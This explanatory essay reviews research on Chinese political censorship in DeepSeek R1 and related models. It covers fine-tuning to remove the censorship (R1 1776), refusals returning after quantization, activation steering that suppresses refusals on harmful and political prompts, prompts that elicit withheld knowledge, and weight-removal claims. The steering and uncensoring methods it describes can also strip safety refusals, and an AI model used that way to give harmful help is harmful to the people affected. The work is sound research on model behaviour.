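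The results for R1 are weak evidence of how much other Chinese models censor. QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts. CrowdStrike warns that Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 could have biases like R1's, but it published comparison figures only for two Western models and the distill.

An audit of a newer Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek model could reuse *R1dacted*'s 96 categories, but it shouldn't rely on the 10,030 prompts alone, since they leave out everything that R1 answered. It would also have to test the downloaded and hosted models separately, because Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B censored far more on Alibaba's website than when they ran it themselves.

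## Attempts to locate or remove the censorship in the weights

R1 usually answers a censored question in full if the prompt makes it reason first, so its weights must contain much of the information it normally leaves out. Researchers and companies have changed the models themselves because prompts can't show where the censorship is in the model or whether anyone can remove it. Fine-tuning and steering can both reduce the censorship considerably, but nobody has shown convincingly which weights are responsible. The companies that released "uncensored" versions published little about what else their changes affected.

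### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of the full R1 that it had fine-tuned to remove Chinese political censorship. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity made it. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, discarding those with personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with a reasoning trace in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

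Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to the *R1 1776* model card, human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade the question or give an overly sanitised answer. They rated none of R1 1776's responses as censored, compared with about 85% for R1, 73% for DeepSeek-V3, 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for GPT-4o.

The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is surprisingly high. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censored only 13.4% of their prompts, but they had kept only prompts that R1 censored. The two models are much closer on Perplexity's questions, which suggests that much of R1's censorship isn't specific to R1.

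Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 reasons as well as R1. On three of four public benchmarks, their scores differed by a few tenths of a point. On the fourth, AIME 2024, *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives 79.8% for R1 1776 and 80.96% for R1. DeepSeek reports 79.8% for R1, so the article may have swapped the two scores. The test has only 30 problems, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence of a difference, whichever model scored higher.

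R1 1776 shows that fairly modest fine-tuning can change R1's political answers without much loss of mathematical ability. It doesn't show that the facts were already in R1's weights, because Perplexity's training data supplied them. Neither the model card nor the news report identifies who or what wrote the replacement answers.

### Refusals that returned in an 8-bit copy

Perplexity's test covered topics its experts already knew about. Rager and colleagues used an automated search for refused topics, which doesn't need a list of topics in advance, to test a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 based on the Llama distill. They ran it on two copies of the model, one with 16-bit weights, as Perplexity had released it, and one with 8-bit weights.

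Quantization reduces the number of bits per weight, which saves memory but rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including human rights, the political system and Taiwan, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy closed its reasoning section at once and apologised, but the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests and the crackdown.

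Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's own API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was serving a quantized model, although the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding could have this effect because fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. Suppose the 8-bit format allows only multiples of 0.008. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.101 to 0.103, both values round to 0.104 and the change disappears. But if it moves a weight from 0.099 to 0.101, the rounded value jumps from 0.096 to 0.104, four times the original change. Rounding therefore disturbs the new model rather than simply restoring the old one, and this could be enough to bring back a behaviour that the fine-tuning had only just suppressed.

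Rager and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but they also searched an 8-bit copy of the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, and it refused none of the Chinese political topics. Quantization alone doesn't produce such refusals, so they probably came from DeepSeek's training, and Perplexity's fine-tuning had not fully removed them.

The result covers only the 70B model, although some later descriptions of it are broader. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the full R1 1776. It would be useful because many people who run the full model will want a smaller copy. The full model takes up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, twice as much as DeepSeek's original release, and the model card links to twelve quantized versions.

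### Skipped reasoning in the Qwen distills

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for activation directions that control censorship. They began with ordinary refusals in eight chat and instruction-tuned models, none of them from DeepSeek. For each model, they computed a direction that separates refusing from complying and used it to steer the model. A moderation model then estimated the probability that each response was a refusal. On a set of harmful requests, steering away from refusal lowered this probability from 0.92 to 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.91 to 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering toward refusal made the same models refuse harmless requests, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.93 in Llama and to 1.00 in Qwen.

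They then tested three R1 distills on 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. They recorded whether each response contained a refusal phrase and whether the model skipped its reasoning.

| R1 distill | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | Politically sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
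| Qwen-7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-7B | Politically sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-32B | Politically sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

(On harmless prompts, the distills refused 2% or less and skipped their reasoning in 3% or less.)

The distills gave no reasoning before at least 95% of their political refusals but usually reasoned before refusing harmful requests, so they seem to handle the two kinds of request differently. In another 33–44% of the responses to political prompts, they skipped the reasoning but didn't refuse. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the Chinese government's line, much like the template answers Naseh and colleagues got from R1.

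These rates are very hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, where the 32B distill censored 0.3% of the prompts. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference, and so may the prompt format. Cyberey and Evans let the distills skip their reasoning, which DeepSeek's recommended format prevents. If Naseh and colleagues used that format, they would have found much less censorship, since reasoning first also removes most of the censorship in R1. Running both sets of prompts in both formats would show how much each factor contributes.

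The low rates in *R1dacted* suggested that R1's censorship came from its final stage of reinforcement learning, which the distills never went through. If the higher rates are right, the censorship more likely came from the 800,000 fine-tuning samples that R1 and the distills share. Some of those samples came from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, which censored 73% of the prompts in Perplexity's test. Any censored answers among them could have taught R1 and the distills to censor. Answers written for an ordinary chat model would also have lacked a reasoning trace, which might be why the models skip theirs. Only DeepSeek can check this, because it hasn't released the data.

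Cyberey and Evans also computed a direction for skipping the reasoning, which they call thought suppression, and tested it on the 7B distill. The direction was strongest on political prompts, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. The distill became more likely to begin reasoning when steered against the direction and more likely to stop at once when steered along it. At the neutral setting, beginning to reason and stopping at once were about equally likely.

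They measured this effect only on the first token after the opening tag. For whole answers, they give examples but no success rate. In one example, the distill refused to explain why the Tiananmen Square incident is a taboo subject, but after steering it listed reasons including political suppression and government censorship. The steering vector contained no facts about China, so the distill must have learned these reasons before steering.

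Researchers can therefore use the direction to control the behaviour, but the model may not store the behaviour there, since many weights in many layers could contribute to the activations along it. Rager and colleagues found that skipping the reasoning isn't enough to make the Llama-70B distill refuse. More probably, the distill learned to associate certain subjects with both an empty trace and a stock answer, and reasoning about the question breaks that association.

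### What censored models know

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured how much suppressed knowledge a model has, which a few examples can't show. They worked mainly with two Qwen3 models.

They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on twelve sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, ten for tuning their methods and 90 for testing. GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 20 times. From its answers they extracted more than 1,500 facts, keeping only those that appeared at least three times and that Gemini 3 Flash verified. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen Square events, for example, the list includes candles and the image of Tank Man. They asked each censored model every question ten times and counted how many of these facts it got right or contradicted.

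Over ten attempts, the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers included 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, they included 73%. The training examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. This is the best evidence that censorship training can leave knowledge largely intact, but it comes from a Qwen model, not R1.

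Even fine-tuning on ordinary chat data made the Qwen models more truthful, though less than fine-tuning on the honesty data did. When Casademunt and colleagues used the same chat questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model, truthfulness fell. They suggest that further training may undo some of the censorship training. If so, when a model answers more freely after an edit and some retraining, the retraining may be the cause.

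The researchers found other signs that the Qwen3 models represent the truth even when their answers are false. When asked to judge one of its own answers as if another model had written it, each model detected falsehoods almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations also detected falsehoods. The researchers had trained these classifiers only on unrelated statements, each shown once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. But a sparse autoencoder gave no clear evidence of hidden knowledge, because most of its features responded to particular words, and the researchers could not identify where the models suppressed what they knew.

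They tested R1-0528 only by prompting, since its size ruled out the experiments that required access to the weights. It scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, and two prompting methods raised the score substantially. The starting score was low even though they ran the model with reasoning switched on. When the January R1 reasoned before answering, nearly all the censorship that Naseh and colleagues found disappeared. DeepSeek may have made the May update censor within its reasoning as well, or the model may still have skipped reasoning on these questions. The scoring could also explain the difference, since it penalises incomplete and inaccurate answers as well as stock ones.

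Casademunt and colleagues also considered the Llama-70B distill but dropped it because it produced false statements much less often than R1. They suspect that some of the original Llama model's openness survived distillation. Rager and colleagues found many refusals in the same distill, which is consistent with its low rate of false statements because a refusal isn't a false statement.

### Multiverse's claim to have found the weights

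In *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed models, presents R1 Slim, which it made by removing more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters. The company says it also located and removed the specific weights that store political restrictions. It then retrained the model to restore its accuracy, a step it calls healing.

Multiverse Computing reports minimal losses on six general benchmarks but gives no scores. It also says extensive tests showed no remaining effect of the political censorship, and illustrates this with example outputs. GPT-5 rated how censored the answers of the original and edited models were.

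R1 Slim's makers removed almost half of the model and then trained what was left, and either step could have weakened the censorship. So even if R1 Slim answers every political question freely, this doesn't show that they found the weights responsible for the censorship. A proper control would remove the same number of other weights, retrain in the same way, and check whether the censorship remained. The retraining data also matters, because training on ordinary chat data made the Qwen3 models more truthful.

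R1 Slim and the quantized R1 1776 were compressed by methods that have little in common, so their contrasting results don't necessarily show opposite effects of compression. Quantization keeps every weight and rounds it, usually without further training. To make R1 Slim, Multiverse removed weights and retrained the rest, expressly to change the model's political answers.

In July 2026 Multiverse Computing applied the approach to newer models in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), this time publishing benchmark scores. GLM 5.1 fell from 42 to 38 on TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line, but rose from 25.6 to 30.2 on a coding benchmark. Qwen 3.6 lost about 3.5 points on a test of following instructions and matched or slightly beat the original on most other tests. The edits had side effects, but they seem small.

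### Whether the censorship is a removable layer

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses R1 to argue against the idea that fine-tuning puts a removable filter over a neutral model. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and the pretraining text already has its own slant and omissions. Lin concludes that R1's censorship is a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model has learned, with external filters added on top.

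This description is sensible but rules out very little, because almost any behaviour a model has learned is partly editable. It is more useful to ask how much effort the edit takes, what else it changes and whether the behaviour comes back. Lin presents no new experiments. His account of R1 relies on DeepSeek's paper, *R1dacted* and a magazine article. He repeats the claim that others identified the parameters most associated with censorship, but does not assess the evidence for it.

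The experiments suggest that the censorship is shallower than "substantial" implies. Naseh and colleagues taught a Qwen model to censor answers about Taiwan using ten examples. Steering, unrelated fine-tuning and even a change of prompt can bring out facts that a censored model usually withholds. In this limited sense, the popular picture of censorship as a layer over existing knowledge is quite accurate, at least for the distills and Qwen3.

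The censorship differs from a removable layer in two other ways. The refusals in the 8-bit R1 1776 suggest that traces of the original training survived Perplexity's fine-tuning, whereas a layer would come off cleanly. There is also no neutral model underneath to recover. An "uncensored" R1's answers about Taiwan depend on its original training text and on the answers someone chose for the new fine-tuning, which is a good reason to take Lin's warning seriously.

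### Missing tests for new slant and lost refusals

Lin recommends treating fine-tuning as real training and checking whether it changes the model's values and abilities. The developers of the "uncensored" versions did check abilities. Perplexity describes its political test as covering evasion and sanitised answers, but doesn't mention whether the new answers were balanced. A model could pass this test by replacing one government's position with another's.

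One steering example shows how hard it can be to tell whether steering has recovered a model's knowledge or given it a new position. When asked about Taiwan's independence, the unsteered 7B distill gave an answer defending the One-China principle. Its answer under moderate steering acknowledged that the question was complex, and its answer under steering stronger than any Cyberey and Evans used in their measurements recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. They present this as evidence that their method counters censorship. But Taiwan's status is disputed, and an answer that ignores the dispute in favour of independence isn't clearly more truthful than the original.

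Casademunt and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, because they used one American model to produce the facts in their test and another to check them. This works well for documented events, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. On contested questions, though, a higher honesty score may partly reflect closer agreement with American models.

Perplexity's model card reports no test of whether its model still refuses harmful requests. Multiverse Computing says R1 Slim's safety protections remain intact but gives no figures. It tested its later models on a benchmark that combines jailbreaks, sensitive requests and Chinese political questions, and describes the result as a shift towards "normal response rates". Its claim that the models are uncensored but not jailbroken would need separate rates for each group, because a higher response rate is a success on political questions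 but a failure on jailbreaks.

The search by Rager and colleagues provides a little independent evidence. The 8-bit copy of the 70B R1 1776 still refused requests about weapons, self-harm, fraud and hacking, but it answered requests about drugs, academic cheating and environmental destruction, all of which DeepSeek's distill refused. The ordinary Llama model answered those too, so the R1 1776 fine-tuning may have removed some of the caution that DeepSeek's training had added. But the search records only whether a model refuses a topic, not how often it gives harmful help.

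A careful edit might remove the censorship but keep the safety refusals, because the Qwen distills almost always skip their reasoning when they refuse political questions and seldom skip it when they refuse harmful ones. Methods that suppress refusals of every kind don't distinguish between the two. A direct test would be to give R1 and R1 1776 the same harmful requests, without external filters, at the same numerical precision and with the same judge.
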